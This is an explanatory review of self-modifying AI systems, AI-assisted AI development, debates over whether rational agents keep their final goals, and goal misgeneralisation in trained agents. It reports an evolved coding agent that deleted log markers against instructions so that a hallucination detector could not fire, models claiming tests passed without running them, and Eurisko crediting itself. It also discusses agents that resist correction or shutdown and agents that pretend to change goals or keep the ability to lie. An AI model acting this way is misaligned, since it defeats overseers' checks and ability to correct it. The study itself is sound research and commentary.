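Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a program that would need no such supervisor, because it would change itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. Its initial software has one part that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms describing the hardware, the software itself, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function u. A typical choice for u is the total reward the machine can expect from now, time t, until the end of its life at time T:

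u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

The proof searcher writes possible replacement programs and looks for a proof that

u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the current program and go on searching)

If a Gödel machine proves that switching to a new program is worth more than continuing to search, it runs that program, which may overwrite any of its software, including the proof searcher. The value of continuing to search includes any better rewrite the machine might find later, so it will not accept a small improvement now if waiting is worth more. Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite is optimal in this sense, as long as the axioms are consistent.

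The machine only has to prove which utility is higher, not calculate either one. It could easily prove, for example, that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the change. In a world where all reward comes from pressing one lever, the best rewrite might delete the proof searcher and leave a program that only presses the lever, turning a machine that could have taken on almost any task into an extremely narrow one.

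No rewrite can alter the parts of memory that the hardware reserves, such as the clock and the inputs that carry rewards. The machine may replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one, which people wrote.

The requirement for proof is also the design's main weakness. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even with unlimited time the machine would have to ignore some real improvements. A worse problem in practice is that nobody knows how to prove whether a change such as giving a coding program an extra tool will help or hurt its performance, which depends on the details of its training. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) recounts that a feasible version was not possible until language models could write code, and that later versions replaced proofs with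 experiments.

### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a language model writes training data used to update its own weights. To learn a passage, the model reads it and writes a "self-edit", a list of statements that follow from the passage. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on the passage and the self-edit, and the model must then answer questions about the passage without seeing it. The paper compares this to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam.

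A second, outer loop trains the model to write more useful self-edits. In each round, the model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the software trains a separate copy of the model on each self-edit. The copies answer the questions, and the software picks the self-edit that helped most with each passage. It then trains the original model to write self-edits more like the ones it picked. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, so a round of 250 would take about two to three hours if the tests ran one at a time.

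Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds with a model of 7 billion weights. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly after studying one passage at a time and after studying 200 together.

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and self-edits, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
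| Passage and statements written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and self-edits, after the outer loop | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The model's own material ended up slightly more useful than material from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Learning to write better self-edits added 7.3 points when the model studied single passages, but only 2.8 when it studied 200 passages together. The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it made more edits.

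In a second experiment, a smaller model worked on puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 by choosing how to train itself. It could rotate or flip the example grids to get more training data, and set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. On eight new puzzles, 72.5% of its self-edits led to the right answer, up from 20% before the outer loop. However, the researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the best settings, and a human-designed configuration solved all of them.

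SEAL could not edit the questions, the answer key or the procedure that turned a self-edit into new weights. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but also limits the model to writing training data and settings for a fixed procedure. Zweiger and colleagues suggest letting the model write the questions it is tested on, so that it could learn from texts that come without questions.

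### A coding agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine leaves the weights alone and changes the harness. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The agent is itself a set of files, so it can work on its own code as it would on anyone else's. Each of the 80 rounds had five steps:

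1. The software picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scorers with few offspring have the best chance, but any agent may be picked.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at test problems and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming problems. If it can still edit code, it gets more, up to 200 for the most promising agents.
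5. If it still works, it joins the archive, even if it did worse than its parent.

The agents gave themselves tools for viewing and replacing a few lines of a file instead of the whole file. They also learned to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, so a stricter rule that kept only improvements would have discarded that lineage.

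The table gives the percentage of problems solved. SWE-bench consists of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot of exercises in several programming languages.

| Test | Original agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot, the 50 problems used in the search | 14.0 | 38.0 |
| Polyglot, all problems | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| SWE-bench, with a newer language model | 19.0 | 59.5 |
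| Polyglot, after a search that used only SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench, after a search that used only Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The best Polyglot agent fell from 38.0% to 30.7% on the full set, while the original agent's score barely changed. The search had evidently selected agents that happened to suit those 50 problems, and the 50% on SWE-bench is probably somewhat too high for the same reason. But the improvements did carry over to another test, as an agent that evolved on SWE-bench did nearly as well on Polyglot as one that evolved on Polyglot.

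Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote all the changes. Progress in that version soon slowed, which is fairly good evidence that the improved agents had become better at improving agents. A run took about two weeks. The agents could not edit the language model's weights, the benchmark, or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

Successors have changed some of these fixed parts. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by the promise of their whole line of descendants instead of their own scores, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools for itself while working on a problem. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) lets agents share experience. Hyperagents (2026) goes furthest by making the procedure for modifying the agent editable too, though it still needs a score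 to determine which edits helped. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits Hyperagents with gains in more than one domain.

### A learning rule discovered by machine

AlphaZero's designers wrote the formula that determined how its network learned from a game. A DeepMind team (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) had a machine discover such a rule, in work published in *Nature*. They replaced the formula with a second neural network, the meta-network, which starts with random weights and so produces useless instructions at first. Many agents learn at once, each in its own environment, and all of them follow the meta-network's instructions. The software measures how well the agents do, works out which changes to the meta-network would have improved their performance, and makes those changes.

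The agents also make predictions whose meaning nobody specified in advance. Some of these turned out to be about large upcoming rewards, or about how varied the agent's own choices would soon become.

Oh and colleagues discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it unchanged on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. They then added both sets to the training environments and discovered a second rule, Disco103. Finally, they tested both rules on a survival game (Crafter), a dungeon game (NetHack) and a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban), none of which they had used for discovery. They report that the rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks and worked well in new environments, even where the agent's observations and actions were very different. Performance improved with the number and variety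 of environments used for discovery.

Here the learning method transfers to new environments, but each one still needs a new agent that learns its own weights, much as AlphaZero did for each game. No agent could edit its own learning rule, and the process that discovered the rule could not edit the rewards or choose the environments.

### What happens when the test is editable

Lenat's program Eurisko raised the worth of heuristics that led to good discoveries. A LessWrong entry edited by Alex_Altair, Dixon-Luinenburg and cubefox describes one heuristic that inserted its own name as the creator of other useful heuristics, so that Eurisko would use it more. The heuristics could also modify any safeguard Lenat added, and he eventually prevented them from modifying a small part of the program.

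A system that edits itself can end up with a false score without any intent to cheat. Suppose an agent solves 20 problems out of 100. One edit gives it a better tool, and it now solves 25. Another edit makes the scoring program report 100 whatever the agent does. A procedure that keeps the highest scorer will keep the second edit, even if it arose by accident. Such edits can also be much easier to find than real improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed 80 rounds to get from 20% to 50%, while faking a score might take one line of code.

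Zhang and colleagues saw something close to this when they gave their system a different problem. With a very long input, the language model sometimes wrote out an imaginary command and its result instead of running the command. It might report that all the tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code put markers in the log whenever it used a real tool. If the markers appeared in text the model had written, the model was imitating a tool. The researchers then ran 150 rounds in which agents scored points for not making up commands and results.

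One agent partly fixed the fault and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two edits in its lineage, but it had not fixed the fault. Against instructions, it had removed the markers from the log, so the model had none to copy and could not trigger the detector.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and this kind of cheating was more common when they left it visible. But the winning edit removed the evidence the detector relied on, without changing the detector itself. A test is therefore safe only if the system can alter neither the test nor the records it uses. Even then, the system may exploit gaps in the test, as Eurisko exploited loopholes in the Traveller rules, although those loopholes were legal and Eurisko's task was to win.

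The Gödel machine avoids the crudest form of the problem because it would use the old test to evaluate a new one. If an edit only made the agent report 100, the old test would still count 20 problems solved. For systems that rely on experiments, Zhang and colleagues suggest including an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest of the system and stop it. Lenat did something similar four decades earlier.

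In the same experiment, people had to do little to change the system's objective. They replaced the scoring rule and used fewer test problems, but left the other settings alone. This was far less work than adapting Watson to medicine, but without the new rule the agents would have kept improving their programming scores.

### How much of AI development AI does

AI companies now use models to help build the next ones. For example, playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better algorithms, made one routine used in training Gemini 23% faster. This cut total training time by only about 1% because the routine took up about a twentieth of that time.

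Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, argues in a personal capacity that faster coding can raise research output only up to a limit if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. If researchers spend half their time on other things, instant coding would at most double their output. The amount of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much it speeds up research.

Staff surveys are also an unreliable measure. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report from Anthropic, which had surveyed its staff about their use of its models, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size and framing, among other things, and its earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

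According to playtech.ro, Logan Kilpatrick, a member of Google DeepMind's technical staff, said in September that the company was already seeing a feedback loop in which better models help build the next ones. The models can help researchers write code, design experiments and evaluate results without necessarily changing their own code or weights. He cited Gemini versions released a few weeks apart as a sign of faster progress. Frequent releases are weak evidence of this, because a company can also release models more often by making each improvement smaller.

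In late November, DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, made the stronger claim that AI's contribution to its own development was driving the recent jump in Gemini's abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He gave no figure for the size of the effect (unwire.hk, 2026, *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升*), and his remarks do not mean that Gemini can develop its successor without people.

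Kavukcuoglu also said that Google would keep people overseeing the process because of the risk of losing control. People at these companies still decide what a new model should be good at, which results to trust, when to release it, and how much to spend. Google's parent company, Alphabet, expects to spend around $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related projects.

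## Would a rational agent change its final goal?

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), rejected the old view that a machine can't change its ultimate goal because it has only the goals people put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, May 1960), he pointed to checkers programs that studied past games and adjusted the weights in their own scoring formulas. After 10 to 20 hours of training, they could beat the people who had programmed them, often with unforeseen tactics. Wiener also worried about machines that act too fast for people to correct. If the rules for victory in a war game did not match what a country wanted, a machine trained on that game might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival.

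Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied to Wiener's 1960 article in the same journal that September. In the part of his reply reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or subsidiary ones derived from them. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, still objected to the article, contrasting it with an earlier Wiener paper that he praised as level-headed.

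The checkers program is evidence for both men's views. Its tactics surprised its author, as Wiener said, but it always played to win. Even Wiener's war machine keeps the goal it was given, which is why it is dangerous. But Samuel was describing machines that could not change their goals. If a machine can rewrite any part of itself, anyone who expects its goal to last has to explain why the machine would not change it.

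### The finality argument

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, gives the name "finality argument" to the usual explanation, which he finds in the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. It has three premises:

1. A rational agent has a well-defined final goal and takes whichever action it expects to serve that goal best.
2. Changing the final goal is itself an action, so the agent judges the change by the goal it has now.
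3. An agent that gives up a goal will usually do less to achieve it.

A rational agent will therefore usually keep its final goal. Totschnig also gives a shorter version of the argument, in which only a higher-ranking goal could justify the change, and by definition no goal ranks above the final one. This version implies that a rational agent would never change its final goal, but it doesn't account for the possibility that a final goal might favour its own replacement.

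The argument for the first premise is that a system with no definite goal would either do nothing or act arbitrarily. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the third premise by arguing that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason to protect the goal from alteration. This reasoning does not apply to subgoals. Bostrom considers the reason to protect a final goal even more basic than the reason to survive, because a program that can copy itself may have no reason to keep any particular copy running as long as something with the same goal keeps running.

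Bostrom's better-known *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine might, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is separate from the finality argument, which is about whether a goal lasts. But the two are often used together, because the thesis denies that the machine would have to stop caring about sand as it became more intelligent.

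Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still plan expertly to satisfy it. Bostrom takes no side on whether such a person is fully rational. The finality argument likewise uses "rational" in a thin sense, which covers only how well an agent pursues its goals. Much of the dispute about the argument is over whether a thicker sense would change the result.

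Bostrom himself lists four situations in which an agent might change its final goal on purpose:

- *Social signalling.* Others may refuse to deal with an agent they can't trust, so it may adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let them check that it has.
- *Social preferences.* Others may care what its goals are, and it may want to please or frustrate them.
- *Preferences about its own goals.* It may have the final goal of becoming, say, an agent that is motivated by compassion.
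- *Storage costs.* Part of a goal may take up a lot of memory and almost never affect a decision, so the agent deletes it.

He adds that some people who don't much like children decide to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake. They may already value becoming someone who cares in this way, or the experience of being a parent. In this case, as in the other four, the reason for adopting a new goal comes from goals the person or agent already has.

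### Clips, staples and three kinds of agent

Suppose an agent's final goal is to make paper clips. If it keeps this goal, it expects to make 100 clips. If it rewrites itself to value staples instead, it expects to make 5 clips and 200 staples. An agent gets one point for each item of the kind it values.

Whether a rational agent would change its final goal depends on which goal it uses to judge the outcomes. If it judges them by its present goal, keeping that goal scores 100 and switching scores 5, so it refuses to switch. If it judges each outcome by the goal it would then have, keeping still scores 100 but switching scores 200, so it accepts. The agent's forecasts are the same in both cases.

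Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turn this difference into a theorem. They represent a goal as a utility function, a rule that gives every situation a number, and they define three kinds of agent by how each one values an action:

- Hedonistic: Q = E[u′ + γV^π]
- Ignorant: Q = E[u + γV^π]
- Realistic: Q = E[u + γV^π′]

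Q is the value of the action, and E is the average over what might happen next. The agent has utility function u and policy π before the action, and u′ and π′ after it. V is the value of everything later. The hedonistic agent scores it with whatever utility function it will have at each moment, and the other two agents score it with u. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less.

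The ignorant agent uses the right goal but wrongly assumes that modifying itself won't change how it behaves. In the example, it expects to make 100 clips even after it starts to value staples.

| Agent | Goal used to score the future | Score for keeping | Score for switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have | 100 | 200 | Switches |
| Ignorant | The present one | 100 | 100 | Indifferent, so it may switch by accident |
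| Realistic | The present one | 100 | 5 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent's best option is to adopt a utility function that gives every situation the maximum score of 1. The total is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9, and no other policy can beat it. They imagine a chess-playing agent that types its moves into a text interface and finds a bug that also lets it type in a new utility function. A hedonistic agent would use the bug to give itself the maximum score for everything, and would stop trying to win. A realistic agent would leave the bug alone because it would foresee that, with the new utility function, its future self would have no reason to win.

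Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function, in all the situations the agent actually reaches. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster. They call it nearly tautological that realistic agents do well by their original goal, since that is what they maximize. But their theorem goes further than an earlier result by Bill Hibbard, who had shown only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified.

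The proof assumes that neither the utility function nor the world's response depends on the modification. Bostrom's exceptions mostly arise where this assumption fails. For example, an agent that wants to become compassionate has a utility function that depends on its own goals. If an agent's partners can inspect its goals, the world's response depends on those goals too. Storage costs don't arise because the model treats memory as free. The theorem covers only changes to the utility function, so a realistic agent that values a reward signal might still tamper with the chess program to make it report a win.

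These results show that the second premise describes only one type of agent. A hedonistic agent can be a flawless maximizer and still discard its goal. A defender of the finality argument can reply that the agent's real goal was always to get a high score by any standard, and that this goal never changed. The reply is consistent, but if every apparent change of goal counts as proof of a deeper goal that stayed the same, the argument can never be wrong and can't predict anything. To make a prediction, we would have to identify the agent's goal before it gets the chance to switch.

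The realistic agent isn't an ideal design in any case. If its makers gave it the wrong goal, it will resist when they try to fix it. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned more about their wishes, it will have an incentive to stop learning, because acting on a later function would achieve less by the standard of its current one.

### When the terms of a goal change their meaning

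Totschnig accepts that an agent judges its options by its goal, but he objects to the assumption that the goal is separate from the agent's beliefs about the world. In his view, a goal's meaning and validity both depend on those beliefs, so an agent that keeps learning may come to change its goal. He calls this *full autonomy*, after Kant's idea of giving oneself the law.

To illustrate how meaning can change, Totschnig borrows an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen. An agent told to maximize the number of paper clips considers using up all the paper in the universe, and all the people who might clip it, to make more. If it decides that the resulting clip-shaped objects wouldn't count as paper clips, it has a reason not to convert everything into them. Totschnig argues that specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes wouldn't avoid the problem, because technical terms depend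 on theories too. The metre, for instance, is defined by the distance light travels in a vacuum in a certain fraction of a second. If physicists turned out to be badly wrong about light, a goal stated in metres could become as puzzling as an instruction to collect phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed escaped from burning things.

Defenders can answer that the agent has only reinterpreted its goal, and they are often right. Suppose a collector tells an agent to buy every genuine Vermeer that comes up for sale, and the agent discovers that a painting it is bidding on is a forgery. It stops bidding, but its goal has not changed, because the instruction already excluded forgeries. If it began to buy Picassos instead, it would have a new goal. A realistic agent would welcome the first change and resist the second. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström,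 2020) makes a similar point about an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Finding a proof changes how the agent acts but not its utility function.

Petersen's question is harder because the original instruction may not contain an answer. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies an even clearer case, in which an agent replaces the model of the world that defined its goal. Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, where atoms are not basic or clearly defined objects. Its old utility function gives no number to the situations its new model describes.

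De Blanc's proposal is to translate the goal. He looks for a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one, choosing the map that lets each model imitate the other's predictions as closely as possible. The new utility of a state s is then

U_new(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) U_old(s′)

where φ(s′ | s) is the probability that the map assigns to the old state s′.

In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at either end, but the places in between look alike. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The map matches the ends of the four-place corridor with the ends of the five-place one, so the right-hand end of the longer corridor gets a utility of 1 and everywhere else gets 0, as most people would expect.

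A different goal would not have translated so neatly. Under the map, the new middle place corresponds to the old second place with probability 0.503 and to the old third place with probability 0.496. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, it would now value the second place at 1 and the middle place at about 0.5. The old goal doesn't imply that the middle place is half as good. That number comes from the translation rule, and another reasonable rule could give a different one. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

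The finality argument doesn't help here. The agent can't use its old goal to rank the translations, because that goal assigns no scores in the new model. So Totschnig is right that a goal's content can change without the agent deciding to abandon the goal, and that people may be unable to predict the result. But calling this autonomy overstates it. If designers supply the translation rule, as de Blanc suggests they do before switching the agent on, the agent may end up with a goal that surprises everyone but that it did not set for itself.

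Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, since these stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the signal only stands in for what the designers care about, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

### Whether understanding can undermine a goal

Totschnig puts more weight on validity, and argues that a general AI would understand people and itself, so it would know that a goal has authority only if it serves something of value. If it learned that it makes paper clips because a programmer typed in that instruction, it would ask what the clips are for. If it found no good answer, it would stop regarding the goal as binding. Totschnig thinks people sometimes change the direction of their lives in this way when they reach a new view of what matters, and that it would be unfair to attribute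 this to confusion.

A weak point in this argument is the step from regarding a goal as unjustified to giving it up. Shannon's chess program pursues checkmate without evaluating whether checkmate is worth pursuing. A general AI could make that evaluation, but to give up its goal it would also need to care about justification, and defenders of the finality argument deny that understanding a reason guarantees caring about it. The AI would also need some value by which to judge its goal of making paperclips. Totschnig argues that it would find new values, whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will. The first two sources support his argument best, because values from them would not depend on the original goal. If values come from the agent's will, an AI built to make paperclips might examine its will and find only the goal of making paperclips.

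Müller and Cannon's *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) approaches the same issue through the meaning of "intelligence". They examine a standard argument that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. One premise is that such an AI would be beyond human control, and the other is the orthogonality thesis. They think the first premise requires *general intelligence*, meaning human intelligence to a greater degree, while the second requires only *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good means to a given end. If so, the two premises can't be combined.

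Müller and Cannon support this with a chess computer that Omohundro imagined. Told to play chess as well as possible, it realizes that it needs electricity and more computing power, and perhaps that it should get rid of anyone who might switch it off. To reach these conclusions, it has to step outside the "frame" of the chessboard and consider the rest of the world. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can do so would never also consider whether winning at chess is important. Defenders of the standard argument expect a superintelligent Go player to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider this distinction arbitrary.

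They compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for ways to carry out his orders, while the general keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. But the general gives up the battle for the sake of the war, so her decision looks like instrumental reasoning on a larger scale. Their better example is an adult who lets a child win at chess because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. But the adult already cares about the child's enjoyment, and it isn't clear what would play that role in an agent that cared only about winning.

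This is close to Häggström's (2021) reply in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Häggström agrees that a superintelligent agent could reflect on its final goal, and thinks it might sometimes do so. But the agent needs a criterion to decide whether another goal would be better, and until it changes its goal, its only criterion is the goal it already has. A clip-maker that considers devoting itself to ecosystems will therefore compare how many clips each choice leads to.

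Häggström also distinguishes two senses in which a thought might be "accessible" to an agent. The agent may be able to consider the thought, or it may be able to conclude that the thought is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider the idea that killing everyone has negative utility. But if "utility" means games won, the idea is false, and a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept a falsehood. He thinks people revise their goals more readily than such a machine would because they don't know clearly what their final goals are.

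Müller and Cannon could object that "negative utility" was never meant to refer to Go. If some outcomes are bad whatever anyone's goals are, then the Go player has missed something true. Häggström concedes that this would defeat most of his reasoning, but he says it would require that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and that discovering them would compel it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and Häggström doubts that they are all true. He also admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a clip-maker couldn't see that ecosystems matter more, Häggström answered that an agent that switched for that reason would never have had clip-making as its final goal. This assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

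Häggström is more convincing about an agent with one precise goal, unless knowing what is moral is enough to motivate the agent. Müller and Cannon's case is stronger for agents that, like people, have several competing concerns, because these agents can use one concern to criticize another. The finality argument's first premise excludes such agents, and it may also exclude trained models, whose apparent goals can shift with further training.

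Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong, another AI risk researcher, with picturing an agent's goal as a point that moves as the agent reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point can come to rest almost anywhere. If all three moral claims are true, it always ends up in the same place. Between these extremes, there might be a limited number of resting places, in which case the starting goal would influence the final one without fully determining it.

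### Giving up a goal for its own sake

In the clip-and-staple example, the realistic agent refused to switch because switching would have left it with 95 fewer clips. Other agents can change which choice produces more clips. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that captures a clip-maker and can read its source code. The captor cares about ecosystems and demands that the clip-maker adopt the same goal. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every clip it comes across. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ clips, as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. Agreeing would produce far more clips, so the clip-maker rewrites its goal.

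The shorter version of the finality argument fails here, because no higher goal is involved and the agent gives up clip-making to get more clips. The word "usually" in the longer version allows for this case. Samuel's account of machine intentions fits less well, because the new goal derives from one that a programmer supplied but isn't subsidiary to that goal. If the heap of clips later burned down, the agent would keep protecting ecosystems.

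Miller and colleagues, who include the Yampolskiy of the redesign test, collect many such cases. They give three conditions under which an agent would probably want to change its utility function:

1. It expects to do better by its old utility function if it makes the change.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

The third condition explains how the first can be met. Others may respond to the agent's goal itself, and they may know that an agent with the old goal would go back on its word. The agent may therefore be unable to get the extra clips by behaving differently while keeping its goal.

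For example, suppose the agent promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Good treatment is worth 10 clips to the agent, and the reward would use up 3. Once Alice has treated it well, giving her the reward would only lose the agent 3 clips, so it won't. Alice foresees this and treats the agent badly, and it gets nothing. If the agent visibly changes its utility function so that it hates to break promises, Alice believes its promise and treats it well, and the agent ends up 7 clips ahead.

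An agent is sometimes better off remaining able to lie. Suppose it has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers will leave the castle alone if they know it is strong, destroy it if they know it is weak, and raid the fields if they are unsure. The agent loses 10 in a raid and 100 if the castle is destroyed. If everyone knows that the agent can't lie, attackers can infer from its silence when the castle is weak, and it loses 50 on average. If everyone knows that it can lie, the attackers learn nothing from what it says, so they raid the fields and it loses only 10.

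An agent often does best by pretending to change its goal, or by hiding a mechanism that will later change it back. Other agents know this and will look for evidence that is hard to fake. A real change therefore makes sense mainly when pretending would probably fail. An agent much more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to change its goal at all. But if many equally matched agents are barely surviving, each may keep giving up a little more of its original goal for an advantage in dealing with the others, until they all have nearly the same utility function.

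Miller and colleagues reject the version of the orthogonality thesis in which intelligence and goals can be combined freely in *every* environment. They argue that a smarter agent will see more reasons to alter its goal. They accept a weaker version, in which almost any combination can exist in *some* environment.

A series of such changes can also lead to an outcome that the original goal would have ranked last. In one of their examples, a clip-maker and a thumbtack-maker form an alliance, and each changes its goal to value both products equally. They then meet a third agent, which loves thumbtacks, hates clips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. With some invented numbers, the clip-maker's two decisions might look like this:

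| Decision | Option | Clips | Thumbtacks | Score by its goal at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Stay alone | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| First | Join the alliance | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Second | Fight | 60 | 60 | ½ × 60 + ½ × 60 = 60 |
| Second | Give in | 0 | 400 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 400 = 200 |

Both times, the agent makes the better choice by the goal it has when it decides, and it ends up trying to rid the universe of clips. It could have protected itself at the first step by adding a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original goal. But the thumbtack-maker would then have had less reason to trust it, because the agent would still have used its original goal to rule out later changes.

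## How the goals of trained models shift in practice

The clip-maker in the finality argument can inspect its utility function and decide to keep or replace it. A trained model has only weights, and nobody can point to one of them as the goal. Training rewards behaviour, so if two goals would produce the same behaviour in every training example, the model could learn either one. People can find out which it learned only by observing it in situations where the two goals would lead to different choices. A claim that a model's goal has shifted is therefore a claim about its behaviour across many situations, and a single bad action is poor evidence for it.

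### Telling a changed goal from a lost skill

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the reward from its training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from a loss of skill. Similarly, a chess player who suddenly loses every game may be ill, but if she is manoeuvring cleverly to get herself checkmated, she has kept her skill and changed her aim.

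Their formal test compares two explanations of a path τ that the agent has taken:

- A goal: p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η_agt(R)
- A fixed rule: p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Under the first explanation, the agent is pursuing a goal, and the sum covers every reward function R it might be pursuing. Under the second, it follows a rule d that picks a move for each position regardless of where the move leads. Each η is the plausibility of a goal or rule before anyone sees the agent's path. If the agent earns little reward but a goal explains its path better than a rule does, it has probably learned the wrong goal.

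Langosco and colleagues tried the test on sample paths through a small maze whose start and goal stayed in the same squares during training. Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better fit.

| Behaviour after the maze changed | Goal, −log p_agt | Fixed rule, −log p_dev | Probability that the agent had a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went to the goal's new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Went to the goal's old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
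| Got stuck | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, so researchers studying language models use rougher checks. They compare the model with an earlier version of itself or with a control trained slightly differently, and they measure its skills separately. Behaviour can still be a misleading guide to a model's goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may fail because the task is too hard, and that an agent with a hidden goal may behave well when good behaviour is useful.

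### A coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues rewarded their agent only for reaching the coin, which they always placed at the far right. After training, they moved the coin. The agent was still good at getting past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

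The CoinRun agent scored badly on a correct objective. Rewarding a chess agent for capturing pieces is a different problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) would call goal misspecification, because the agent scores well on an objective that the designer got wrong.

The agent might have been heading for the wall behind the coin instead of just moving right. To check, the researchers let it pass through the wall, and it kept going all 114 times it reached the wall. However, a separate part of the agent, which estimated future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so it may be wrong to assume that a trained system has a single goal.

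In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key made sense. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use, because it had come to pursue this subgoal for its own sake.

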